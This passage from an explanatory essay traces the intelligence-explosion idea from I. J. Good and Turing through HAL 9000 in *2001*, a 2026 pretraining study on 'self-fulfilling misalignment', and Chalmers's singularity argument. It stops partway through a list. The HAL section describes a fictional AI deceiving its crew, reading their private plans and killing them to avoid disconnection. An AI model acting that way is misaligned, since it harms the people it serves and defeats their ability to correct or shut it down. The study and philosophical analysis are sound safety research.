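# The intelligence explosion and losing control of superintelligent AI, from I. J. Good and HAL 9000 to present evidence

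## What I. J. Good argued in 1965

An intelligence explosion is a sharp speed-up in the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI improving AI, so that years of progress take months or less. Writers usually expect it to lead to superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual work. They disagree about whether it can happen and whether people could still control the machines if it did. The British statistician Irving John Good (1916–2009) gave the idea its classic form in a 1965 paper.

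During the Second World War, Good worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's code-breaking centre, where he was Alan Turing's chief statistician for much of the war. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary maker James Barrat reports that the two men talked there about intelligent machines and an automatic chess player. Barrat also credits Good with half the theory behind Colossus, the electronic machine that helped to read German ciphers. After the war Good worked on computers at Manchester, as Turing did, and in 1967 he moved to Virginia as a professor of statistics. He also advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

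### The argument

Good (1965) opens *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by saying that the survival of man "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He offers little support beyond saying that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve the problems "created by microbes and men" as well as the social problems it would itself create. Barrat connects the opening with the Cold War, and the dates fit. Good gave the first of the talks behind the paper in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and finished a draft the following April.

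The argument that made the paper famous takes up one paragraph:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
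5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's claim that design is intellectual work is hard to dispute, and it nearly follows that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. If people managed to build the first one, something far better at design than people ought to manage the next. An explosion is harder to establish, because the argument leaves open how much better each new machine would be and how long it would take to design. If each generation brought a smaller gain than the one before, or needed more time, the improvements might level off. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he did not supply the premise needed to rule this out. Later versions of the argument, such as the philosopher David Chalmers's, state that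 premise explicitly.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had been more careful. The doubts raised in that volume have held up better than most of the engineering in the 1965 paper. By "explosive" Good meant far faster than any science had ever moved. He allowed that machines might hit a ceiling, leaving them excellent at retrieving information and writing a good deal of uninspired poetry, but he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. One of his notes adds that a brain with too many neurons might become "mentally unbalanced", much as a business or a country can grow too large. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very high-quality artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them.

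In 1965 Good answered two objections. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that nobody need bother to build a machine as intelligent as a person, because people can already produce human brains more easily in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably get ultraintelligence "at double the cost". He gave no calculation, but presumably thought that an ordinary mind and an exceptional one need much the same machinery, so nearly all the difficulty lies in reaching the ordinary level. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine declines to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that even a selfish machine could improve itself, bit by bit, "out of all recognition".

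Good also suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes. An earlier author had estimated Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more. Good added that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might make the human race redundant, and its value would then be negative.

### Keeping the machine under control

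Good found it curious that people so seldom made his point about the last invention outside science fiction, and added that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. Barrat complains that people who quote the paragraph often drop the proviso about docility. *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, on the website History of Information, for example, ends its quotation at "need ever make" and replaces Good's comma with a full stop, which makes the passage read as a promise.

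Good's proviso is odd because he expected the machine itself to explain how to control it. People would therefore need the machine to be docile before they had any method of controlling it, and they would have to trust its explanation. A machine that was not docile could give a false explanation, and people, who would be far less capable than it in every intellectual activity, would struggle to notice.

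Turing had raised the worry in public fourteen years earlier, in *Can digital computers think?* (1951), a talk for BBC radio on 15 May. It was one of five talks by British computing pioneers. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004), which draws on the surviving transcripts, found repeated reassurances in the series that the new machines were not heading toward the "electronic brains" of the newspapers. Turing was something of an exception. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Turing's remark that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Turing added that even if people kept the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would as a species feel greatly humbled.

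Turing briefly mentioned the power switch as one way people might keep control of machines. He did not ask whether a machine cleverer than its operators would let them reach the switch, or whether it would behave well until the chance to use it had passed. Much of the later debate about control concerns these questions.

Turing (1951) was blunter in another radio talk of about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He thought it probable that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, and at some stage people should expect them to take control. The article *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) quotes him as calling the prospect remote but "not astronomically remote", and as expecting it, if it came at all, within the next millennium. Good proposed a more powerful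 mechanism for improvement than conversation, in which machines build their successors.

Good's ideas about control shifted over the years. In a December 1958 lecture at IBM on the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, he already described an "explosion" that would begin when a good enough machine started designing a better one. In the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good wrote that the outcome could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he wrote, would be to "give them the aim of serving human beings".

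By 1962 Good wanted there to be, eventually, only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed, the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves together, which he called a possible route to world government. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this (his paragraph ends with "Oracles of the world unite!"), but the scenario assumes that the machines would settle the rivalry between the countries that built them.

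The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later complained, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, that Good had captured "the essence of the runaway" without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. His complaint is fair to the 1965 paper, which mentions the danger in only a few clauses, but it is less fair to Good himself because he had written about extermination in 1959.

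Good eventually went further than his critic. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked for a short biography, which he wrote in the third person. In it he said he now suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his paper, written during the Cold War, should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings." Barrat prints these lines from a copy given to him by Leslie Pendleton, Good's friend and long-time assistant.

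Good's change of mind is recorded in a few sentences of an unread note, with one reason attached. It doesn't show whether his original argument was sound, but the reason still matters. In 1965 he thought the outcome depended on whether the machine was docile. By 1998 he thought that rivalry between countries would defeat any attempt to hold the machines back, though in 1962 he had expected the machines to end that rivalry.

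### Which parts lasted

Good's predicted dates were wrong. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or roughly 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he predicted 1978. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. These errors count against Good's sense of how hard the engineering was, and so against his unsupported estimates, such as "double the cost". They don't refute his argument, which is about what happens if such a machine exists.

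The hardware Good imagined never arrived either. He proposed connecting the machine's artificial neurons with tiny short-range radio transmitters and representing the strength of a connection by the accuracy of the tuning. His theory of the brain modified the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that stay active together for up to half a second or so. Good added smaller "subassemblies" that stay active for perhaps ten seconds after the main group has tired. He thought these subassemblies link one thought to the next and carry the meaning of what a person has just heard. Today's AI engineers do not build on that theory, but modern networks do share its idea that a memory spreads across many neurons, each of which serves in many memories.

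Other parts of the paper have aged well. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of components working at once, and the chips that train today's AI systems are massively parallel. He reasoned that electronic components might run a million times faster than neurons, but the human cortex, on his figures, has about five billion neurons working in parallel, each with thousands of connections. A machine that did one thing at a time would still fall short of the brain, even with that speed advantage. He wasn't certain of this, because reliable parts might need less redundancy than a brain does.

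He also expected the machine to use an artificial neural network and to learn from experience, much as a child does, by positive and negative reinforcement. It would need to be skilled with ordinary language so that people could teach it quickly and it could later teach them. He thought people would not have to solve the problems of meaning first, because the network might learn meaning itself. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learned language from enormous quantities of text without a hand-written theory of meaning.

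In *Can machines become more intelligent than man?*, the businessman Nigel Toon (2016) credits Good with foreseeing parallel hardware, reinforcement learning and, in effect, backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. Toon's company sold parallel chips for AI, so he had a commercial interest in this assessment. He is generous about backpropagation. Under Good's rule, which was local and partly random, a connection that helped a neuron to fire had a small chance of growing one step stronger, and an idle one had a small chance of weakening. Backpropagation instead calculates how much each connection contributed to the network's error and adjusts them all accordingly.

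### How AI research works now

Good's argument depends on what "designing a better machine" involves, and that has changed since he wrote. A modern AI system is a neural network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the network instead of writing its abilities in by hand. It first learns to predict the next word in large amounts of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Further stages reward the network for following instructions, solving mathematical problems or finishing programming tasks. A large training run can use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

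Once training ends, developers can copy the weights and run many instances of the system at the same time, for customers or for their own research. Running them takes chips, as training does, and so do the experiments that fill most of a researcher's week. To test an idea for a better network design, mix of training data or reward, researchers train small models with and without the change, compare the results, and try the promising ideas at a larger scale. Many ideas fail, and some that work in small models stop working in big ones. Researchers use the word *compute* for the hardware and computing time used in training, running the systems and experiments.

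AI progress comes from improvements in hardware and software. Better hardware means faster chips or more of them. This depends on factories, machine tools and power supplies, and a new chip design or factory takes years. Better software means algorithms, data and code that get more ability out of the same chips. Software can improve faster because a laboratory that finds a better training method can use it in its next run without building anything.

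The distinction matters because Good thought about self-improvement largely in terms of equipment. His machines acquire new parts, grow larger, or design something "more economical". Present-day debate centres on the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep finding better algorithms while the stock of chips stays fixed. This would not have to wait for new factories, but the need for experiments might still slow it, since new training ideas have to be tested and tests require compute. How much this would limit progress is one of the main points in dispute.

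Good's loop starts when a machine surpasses everyone at every intellectual task. In practice, AI can help with its own development long before that, for example by writing code or running experiments that people have designed. *Recursive self-improvement* is the general name for a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Such a loop may keep accelerating, or it may only add something to the ordinary pace of progress.

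*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, called fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as a fast one, in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems whose abilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole. Good expected a fast takeoff before the word had this use. In the 1959 lecture he argued that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size, so the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and "give human beings a chance to adapt".

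A short transition would make control harder because it would leave little time to find and correct mistakes. *Loss of control* means a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their interests. It could happen without an intelligence explosion, if people handed over more and more to systems they did not understand well enough to overrule. An explosion could also, in principle, leave people in charge, if the machines were as docile as Good hoped. We therefore need evidence on whether progress would run away if AI systems took over the work of improving AI, and on whether people could stay in control if it did.

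## HAL 9000: what the film shows and what a story can prove

*2001: A Space Odyssey* opened in Washington on 2 April 1968, about three years after Good published his argument. The director, Stanley Kubrick, wrote the screenplay with the science fiction author Arthur C. Clarke, whose novel of the same name came out after the film, according to Smithsonian magazine's *"2001" Celebrates 50 Years*. Good advised Kubrick, but there is little evidence that he shaped the film's computer, HAL 9000. HAL kills most of its crew and escapes human control, but it never designs a better machine, so the film does not show an intelligence explosion.

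### What Good and Minsky contributed

Good visited the studio. The statistician David Banks, who published a long interview with him in 1996, also published a photograph of Good with Frederick Ordway, one of the film's technical advisers, at Borehamwood in Hertfordshire during the production. According to *In Memoriam* (2009), an obituary from Virginia Tech, his last university, Good went to "Hollywood" in 1967. That is probably a mistake, since Kubrick made the film in England, and the Virginia Tech library says Good consulted on it before he moved to America that year.

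What Good told Kubrick is much harder to establish, and two obituaries offer only guesses. The library writes that HAL "presumably owed much to the mind of Jack Good". The Guardian's *Irving John "Jack" Good* says his 1965 writings on machine intelligence "must have" made him the obvious man to ask.

Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave a fuller account in *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, a 2011 Web of Stories recording. He recalls that Kubrick first came to ask about computer graphics. Kubrick toured the laboratories that had any, decided that animators did better work, and had artists draw the film's flickering displays by hand. He then invited Minsky to the studio and asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky replied that their voices would be very good, but he doubted that they would understand much of what they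 said. In *I created part of 2001*, Minsky adds that he sketched the mechanical hands of the ship's small work pods on the back of an envelope, and that Kubrick built exactly those.

A report from the time makes Minsky's advice sound more hopeful. In Jeremy Bernstein's 1966 *New Yorker* profile of Kubrick, partly reproduced on the blog Afflictor, Kubrick asks Minsky whether the things he plans to have his computers do are likely by 2001, and is pleased to learn that they are. Minsky may have adjusted his memory to fit what happened later, or Bernstein may have heard only Kubrick's version. Either way, Kubrick was asking what computers would be able to do, not whether they would turn on people. Minsky says in *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron* that Kubrick would not tell him the plot, so he knew only that there would be an intelligent machine. David Stork, who edited a book of essays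 about HAL, writes that nobody except Kubrick and Clarke had more influence than Minsky on the film's vision of computing. That may be true of how HAL talks and what it can do, but Minsky can't have advised Kubrick on whether the killings were plausible.

Clarke put both advisers into the novel. IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* quotes a passage from page 92 that says "Minsky and Good had shown how neural networks could be generated automatically" in the 1980s, following any learning program. In the novel, engineers could then grow an artificial brain much as a human brain develops. Nobody would ever know the precise details of such a brain, which would be far too complex for people to understand anyway.

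The passage is genuine, but the discovery it describes is fictional. Clarke was writing in the 1960s about the 1980s, and Minsky and Good never produced such a result. Good later wished that Clarke had said the 1990s. Both men had thought about learning networks. The machine Good proposed in 1965 was a neural network that would learn from experience, and Minsky had built an early machine that simulated one. Minsky was also a sceptic, and in 1969 he and Seymour Papert published a book proving limits on what simple networks could compute. Clarke's remark about complexity was more accurate, because today's developers also train networks whose workings they cannot fully understand. This passage is the closest the story comes to Good's intelligence explosion, but the brain that the learning program grows does not go on to design the next one.

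### How the crew lose control

HAL runs the spaceship *Discovery* on a voyage to Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, while three scientists hibernate on life support that HAL maintains. HAL chats with the two men, beats Poole at chess and asks to see Bowman's drawings. Unlike them, it knows that the ship's mission is to find out why an alien object dug up on the Moon sent a signal towards Jupiter.

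During a conversation, HAL tells Bowman it suspects there are "some extremely odd things about this mission". Moments later it reports that a part which keeps the ship's antenna pointed at Earth will fail within three days. Bowman goes out in a pod to fetch the part, and he and Poole find nothing wrong with it. HAL proposes putting it back and waiting for it to fail. Mission Control then reports that an identical HAL 9000 on Earth disagrees with the prediction. HAL attributes the discrepancy to human error.

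Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod where they think HAL can't hear them. They agree to put the part back and, if it does not fail, to disconnect HAL's higher functions. HAL reads their lips through the window. When Poole goes outside to reinstall the part, HAL drives a pod at him and he dies in space. Bowman takes another pod to recover the body and leaves his helmet behind. While he is away, HAL switches off the life support of the three hibernating crew members.

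HAL then refuses to let Bowman back in. It says it knows that he and Poole were planning to disconnect it, and that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. Bowman gets inside through the emergency airlock, an ending that *2001 Double Take* (Garfinkel, 1997) retold in *Wired*. He removes HAL's memory modules one at a time while HAL pleads, says that it is afraid, and sings a song from its early training. A recorded message then tells Bowman the purpose of his voyage for the first time.

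Turing had mentioned turning off the power as a way to keep machines subservient. *Discovery* has the equivalent of a power switch, and the astronauts know where it is, but they must first agree to use it, and HAL learns of their plan from the discussion. They also depend on HAL, the machine they want to correct, for the doors, the pods and the air. Their one independent check, HAL's twin on Earth, works, and without it they would have had much less reason to doubt HAL's report.

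### Why HAL kills, and whether it is to blame

HAL tells Bowman why it is shutting him out, but the film never explains HAL's false fault report, which could be an honest error or a lie. In an interview, Kubrick said that highly intelligent computers would develop emotions and eventually human mental disorders, and he described HAL's behaviour as a nervous breakdown.

The familiar explanation for the killings comes from Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982). HAL's makers built it to report information truthfully, but it then received orders to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. Neither instruction looks dangerous alone, but as LIMSWiki's *HAL (robot)* summarizes, HAL could obey both by killing the crew, because there would be nobody left to deceive.

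Clarke's 1968 novel already gave part of this explanation. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020), an essay first published in Stork's book in the 1990s, quotes the novel on HAL's "conflict between truth, and concealment of truth". That conflict causes HAL's mistakes, which HAL would deny making, but the killings have another cause. HAL learns that the crew may disconnect it, which it imagines as a terrible unconsciousness, and it decides to protect itself and continue the mission alone.

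The two versions have different lessons for control. If HAL killed because its orders contradicted each other, its operators could have prevented the deaths by giving it consistent orders. If it killed to avoid being disconnected, consistent orders might not have helped, because a machine with almost any important task has some reason to avoid being switched off.

Dennett asks whether a court could convict HAL of murder. The law requires a guilty mind, meaning purposes and beliefs, or negligence, but it does not require feelings. Dennett thinks that the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996, already had something like purposes and beliefs about chess. It could not be guilty of anything, partly because no chess move is a crime and partly because it could not reflect on its own aims. In Dennett's view, moral responsibility requires beliefs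 about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires. HAL seems to have these, since it notices that it is puzzled and complains that it can't put a suspicion out of its mind. This capacity also brings the ability to deceive. When HAL tells Bowman that it still has the greatest enthusiasm for the mission, it might be sincere or playing for time.

Dennett then goes through the excuses that courts accept from people. HAL may have been insane, if a damaged part or the stress of the mission caused something like an emotional breakdown. Its training may have amounted to brainwashing, if it could no longer respond to reasons, though Dennett finds little evidence for this beyond the mistake itself. As HAL's defence counsel, he would argue duress. He says Bowman's removal of the modules was assault, since someone could put them back and HAL therefore faced a coma, not death. But HAL may not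 have understood the difference, in which case its trainers share the blame for not explaining it. If HAL believed the mission would fail without it, and valued the mission above everything, it was in a dilemma that a person could also face.

This defence is flawed. The three sleepers had threatened nobody, and when HAL killed Poole the astronauts had agreed only to run a test and disconnect HAL if it failed. For the question of control, though, it would be more worrying if the defence succeeded, because then a sane machine, reasoning well from the aims its makers gave it, would have killed four people.

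### HAL by Good's standard

HAL falls well short of Good's ultraintelligent machine. Kubrick thought HAL was as intelligent as human beings, possibly more so. It wins at chess and learns the astronauts' secret by reading their lips, but its twin disputes its diagnosis. It also fails to stop Bowman from entering through the emergency airlock without a helmet, which a machine far more intelligent than people would presumably have prevented. Bowman then disconnects it by hand.

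HAL doesn't improve itself either. It doesn't write a better version of its own program or build a successor. It also doesn't acquire new equipment, which Good thought even a selfish machine could do.

The wider world of the film also fits badly with Good's prediction. HAL became operational in 1992 in the film and in 1997 in the novel, so by 2001 machines about as clever as people have existed for years. Dennett points out that once engineers had trained a single HAL, they could copy it by the thousand. If Good was right, some of those copies could have been designing a better computer. Perhaps nobody asked them to, or perhaps HAL is not good enough at design to start an intelligence explosion. Neither Kubrick nor Clarke takes up the question, though Good, who had made it famous, was one of their advisers.

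The film depicts a loss of control without an intelligence explosion. It affects only five people on one ship and ends when the survivor disconnects HAL. HAL needs only roughly human ability, control of the doors and the air, knowledge that the crew lack, and a reason to carry on without them. Good's 1965 condition that the machine be docile concerns one far cleverer than its makers. HAL is much less capable than that, and is dangerous because of what people have connected it to.

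### What a story can prove

MGM, the studio behind the film, encouraged people to take it as a forecast, promising in a 1968 brochure that everything in the film could happen within three decades.

In a 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on the dangers of AI, complained that people who use films to argue about AI treat invented events as though somebody had observed them. Even when they know the film is fiction, they tend to start from its version of the future, adjust too little, and neglect outcomes that no film has shown. A story also doesn't show how likely its events are. A forecaster should spread belief over many possible futures, but a storyteller has to pick one and fill it with detail, and each added detail makes the story more vivid but the whole sequence less likely.

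Good's own statistics make the objection precise. In his interview with Banks he described one concept as an obsession of his, the *weight of evidence*. It is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which compares how probable an observation E is if a hypothesis H is true with how probable it is if H is false:

$$W = \log \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Kubrick wanted a gripping film, and he would have been about as likely to make one in which an AI turns on its operators whether or not advanced AI systems will tend to do so. The ratio of those two probabilities is therefore close to 1, and its logarithm, the weight of evidence, is close to 0. The film would at least have reflected an expert's opinion if Minsky, one of the consultants, had read the script and found the mutiny plausible, but Kubrick kept the plot from him.

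Bowman's victory over HAL is also a plot requirement, because someone has to travel on to Jupiter. A viewer who concludes from it that a determined person can always shut the computer down in time is generalising from fiction, just as much as a viewer who expects a murderous computer.

Still, Good thought science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously, and Wilks argues that it is relevant to the dangers of AI. The best reason is that a story can make a possibility clear. This is useful when somebody claims that something could not happen, for example that people could never lose control of a computer because they could always switch it off. The film shows a chain of events in which relying on the off switch fails, and no step requires a machine of godlike intelligence. Viewers can then ask the same questions about a real system as about HAL, and look for the answers in that system: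 whether it controls the means of its own shutdown, whether it can learn of its operators' plans, and whether anything independent checks its reports.

Even this modest use requires a coherent story, and a good storyteller can hide a contradiction. Dennett found one in HAL. In the film, HAL tells a BBC interviewer that the 9000 series computers are all foolproof and incapable of error "by any practical definition of the words", yet HAL's name is short for "heuristically programmed algorithmic computer". Heuristic methods save time by taking shortcuts that sometimes fail, so a heuristic computer that cannot make mistakes is close to a contradiction. Dennett calls this the weakest point in Clarke's narrative. Much of the drama depends on HAL's supposed infallibility, because a crew who expected occasional errors might have treated the false alarm as a maintenance problem.

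### Stories about hostile AI as training data

Fiction might also affect how AI behaves, apart from any value it has as evidence. Language models learn from text that includes stories in which computers deceive and kill people. A chatbot is a language model playing the part of an AI assistant, and it could have learned some of that part from HAL. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) was the first controlled study of this worry. The paper's term for the feared effect is "self-fulfilling misalignment". An AI is *misaligned* when its goals or behaviour depart from what its developers or users intend.

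They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. The models differed in what they read about AI:

- The baseline model read ordinary text, mostly from the web.
- For the filtered model, the researchers removed documents that discuss AI or describe sinister non-human minds. They give "Hal-9000" as an example of what the filter caught. It flagged about 9% of the text, and they filled the gap by repeating other documents.
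- The third model read everything the baseline did, plus about 1% of artificial documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes the misaligned option.
- The fourth read the same amount of added text in which the AI behaves well.

Other language models wrote the added documents, in forms that included research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plot summaries.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action would help an AI pursue many different goals, for instance by letting it avoid shutdown or gain resources. In one scenario, which resembles Good's loop, the AI is designing its own successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers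 based the other 1,503 on textbooks and left them out of the documents, to test whether any effect would carry over to new situations.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Hostile-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

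The weakest effect in the table is the one people worry about with HAL, that hostile stories make models worse. The hostile documents raised the rate by six percentage points on the situations they described and did not change it on the rest. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the third model's 51% is no sign of a general preference for acting badly, although strong preferences on particular questions could still average out to about 50%.

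The filtered model is better evidence that existing text does harm, since its rate fell on both sets of questions. But the filter removed most discussion of AI, including news and technical writing about safety. Removing any of that text could have caused the fall, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of fiction.

Developers train models further before releasing them. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely, then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. In the covered situations, the baseline model now chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on the well-behaved examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained on the hostile documents also did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.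 But timing seems to matter, because some versions with hostile text added late in training stayed worse even after the safety training.

The models were small and much less capable than the leading ones. The researchers could not afford to repeat the training runs, so they cannot say how much the results would vary by chance. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting over hours with real tools, and the later training left out methods that the leading laboratories now use. The well-behaved examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. The large improvement from those examples is the most convincing result, because it carried over to the held-back questions and remained after the later training.

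Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues think this is because many of the good examples show an AI that considers the harmful action and decides against it, whereas the filtered model had read very little about AIs in dangerous situations. If they are right, developers would gain little by removing HAL from the training data, and would do better to add stories in which a computer in HAL's position considers killing the crew but tells them the truth instead.

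## Does one smarter machine lead to far smarter ones? The philosophical argument

In his 1965 paragraph, Good gave a reason to expect each machine to be better than the one before, but he didn't say by how much. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers wrote the argument out in numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. He uses "singularity" to mean the kind of intelligence explosion Good described.

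### The premises

"AI" in Chalmers's paper means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion, each with the proviso that no "defeater" intervenes:

1. People will build AI "before long".
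2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow "soon after".
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow just as promptly.
4. Superintelligence will therefore arrive, after roughly the sum of those three periods.

By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. He needs this narrow definition because the conclusion would be trivially true if a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence.

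Chalmers gives two arguments for human-level AI. If the brain is a machine, engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, also titled *The Singularity*, he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because of an objection from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. They argued that intelligence may be an extraordinarily rare accident, and that any people who ask about it will find that it evolved on their planet, so its evolution on Earth doesn't show that it is easy to produce.

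The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at it does not produce smarter children. Simulating a brain may not be extendible either, because a more accurate simulation only copies the same mind more faithfully. Machine learning looks extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's systems come from machine learning, so the step from AI to AI+ looks more plausible now than it did in 2010.

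The commentator Igor Aleksander objected that nobody could design a machine beyond human intelligence without a complete psychology of the human mind. Chalmers replied that a learning system need not become intelligent the way humans do. Developers have since trained very capable networks whose workings they cannot fully explain, which supports his reply.

### The proportionality thesis

For the step from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers imagines a chain of machines. The first is an AI+ that exceeds its creator's intelligence by some amount, δ. Each machine creates the next, which is more intelligent by at least δ. If every machine can create such a successor, and does, then enough steps add up to superintelligence.

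The chain depends on the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". Good's own reasoning supports a weaker claim. If people build the best machine they can, and it is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine better than itself. Each machine can therefore be better than the last, but intelligence could rise at every step and still never pass a fixed level.

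Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before. After *n* generations the level is 1.1ⁿ times the start, which doubles by the eighth generation and passes a hundredfold at the forty-ninth. Now take an example that Chalmers raises against himself, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on:

$$1.1 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times 1.0125 \times \cdots \approx 1.214$$

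Intelligence still rises in every generation, but it never gets more than about 21% above its starting level. The individual gains add up to 20%, and compounding adds the rest.

Gains can also shrink more slowly than that. In the last column below, each gain is 10% divided by the generation number, and the figures are multiples of the starting level.

| Generation | 10% every time | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … |
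|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |
| Eventually | no limit | 1.21 | no limit |

In the last column, intelligence has no ceiling, yet it takes more than 600 generations to double. Diminishing returns therefore don't prove that intelligence has a ceiling, and growth without a ceiling can still be too slow to be an explosion. The outcome depends on how fast the gains shrink. In *New report*, his announcement of a 40,000-word paper on the subject, Yudkowsky asks whether a process that reinvests its gains in intelligence will "die out or blow up".

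The table counts generations but does not show how many years they take. Chalmers treats speed separately. If machines do the designing and each generation thinks twice as fast as the last, a step that first took two years then takes one year, then six months, and infinitely many steps would fit into four years. As he says, physics rules out infinitely many steps, but a great deal could happen before physical limits stopped the speedup. He adds that even if intelligence levelled off, much faster thinking would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion.

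Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis. He thinks a 10% gain would, if anything, lead to a gain of much more than 10% in the next generation. His evidence is that the fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, "a computer and nothing of importance".

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) raises four objections to this example. The example samples one moment at the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that high returns would last through many generations. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so the example concerns design ability, not intelligence. Turing's machines probably had no design ability at all, which makes them a poor model for a chain of machines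 that each design the next. Turing himself was, judging by his designs, very far above average at designing things, so the initial difference may not have been small. Thorstad is right on all four points, and they leave the thesis with very little direct support.

A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks came up with a parody of the argument. A superteacher is someone who teaches better than every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain would bring diminishing returns in any case. The two cases may well differ, because an engineer can enlarge a neural network but a teacher can't enlarge a pupil's brain. But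 since the parody has the same form as Good's argument, that form alone can't make Good's conclusion believable.

### What Chalmers thinks could stop it

Chalmers sorts the obstacles by the part of the argument they would block:

- *Structural obstacles* break the chain of improvement. Human intelligence may already be near the maximum, people may be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns may diminish.
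- *Correlation obstacles* leave the chain intact but make it uninteresting, because the ability that grows does not bring other important abilities with it.
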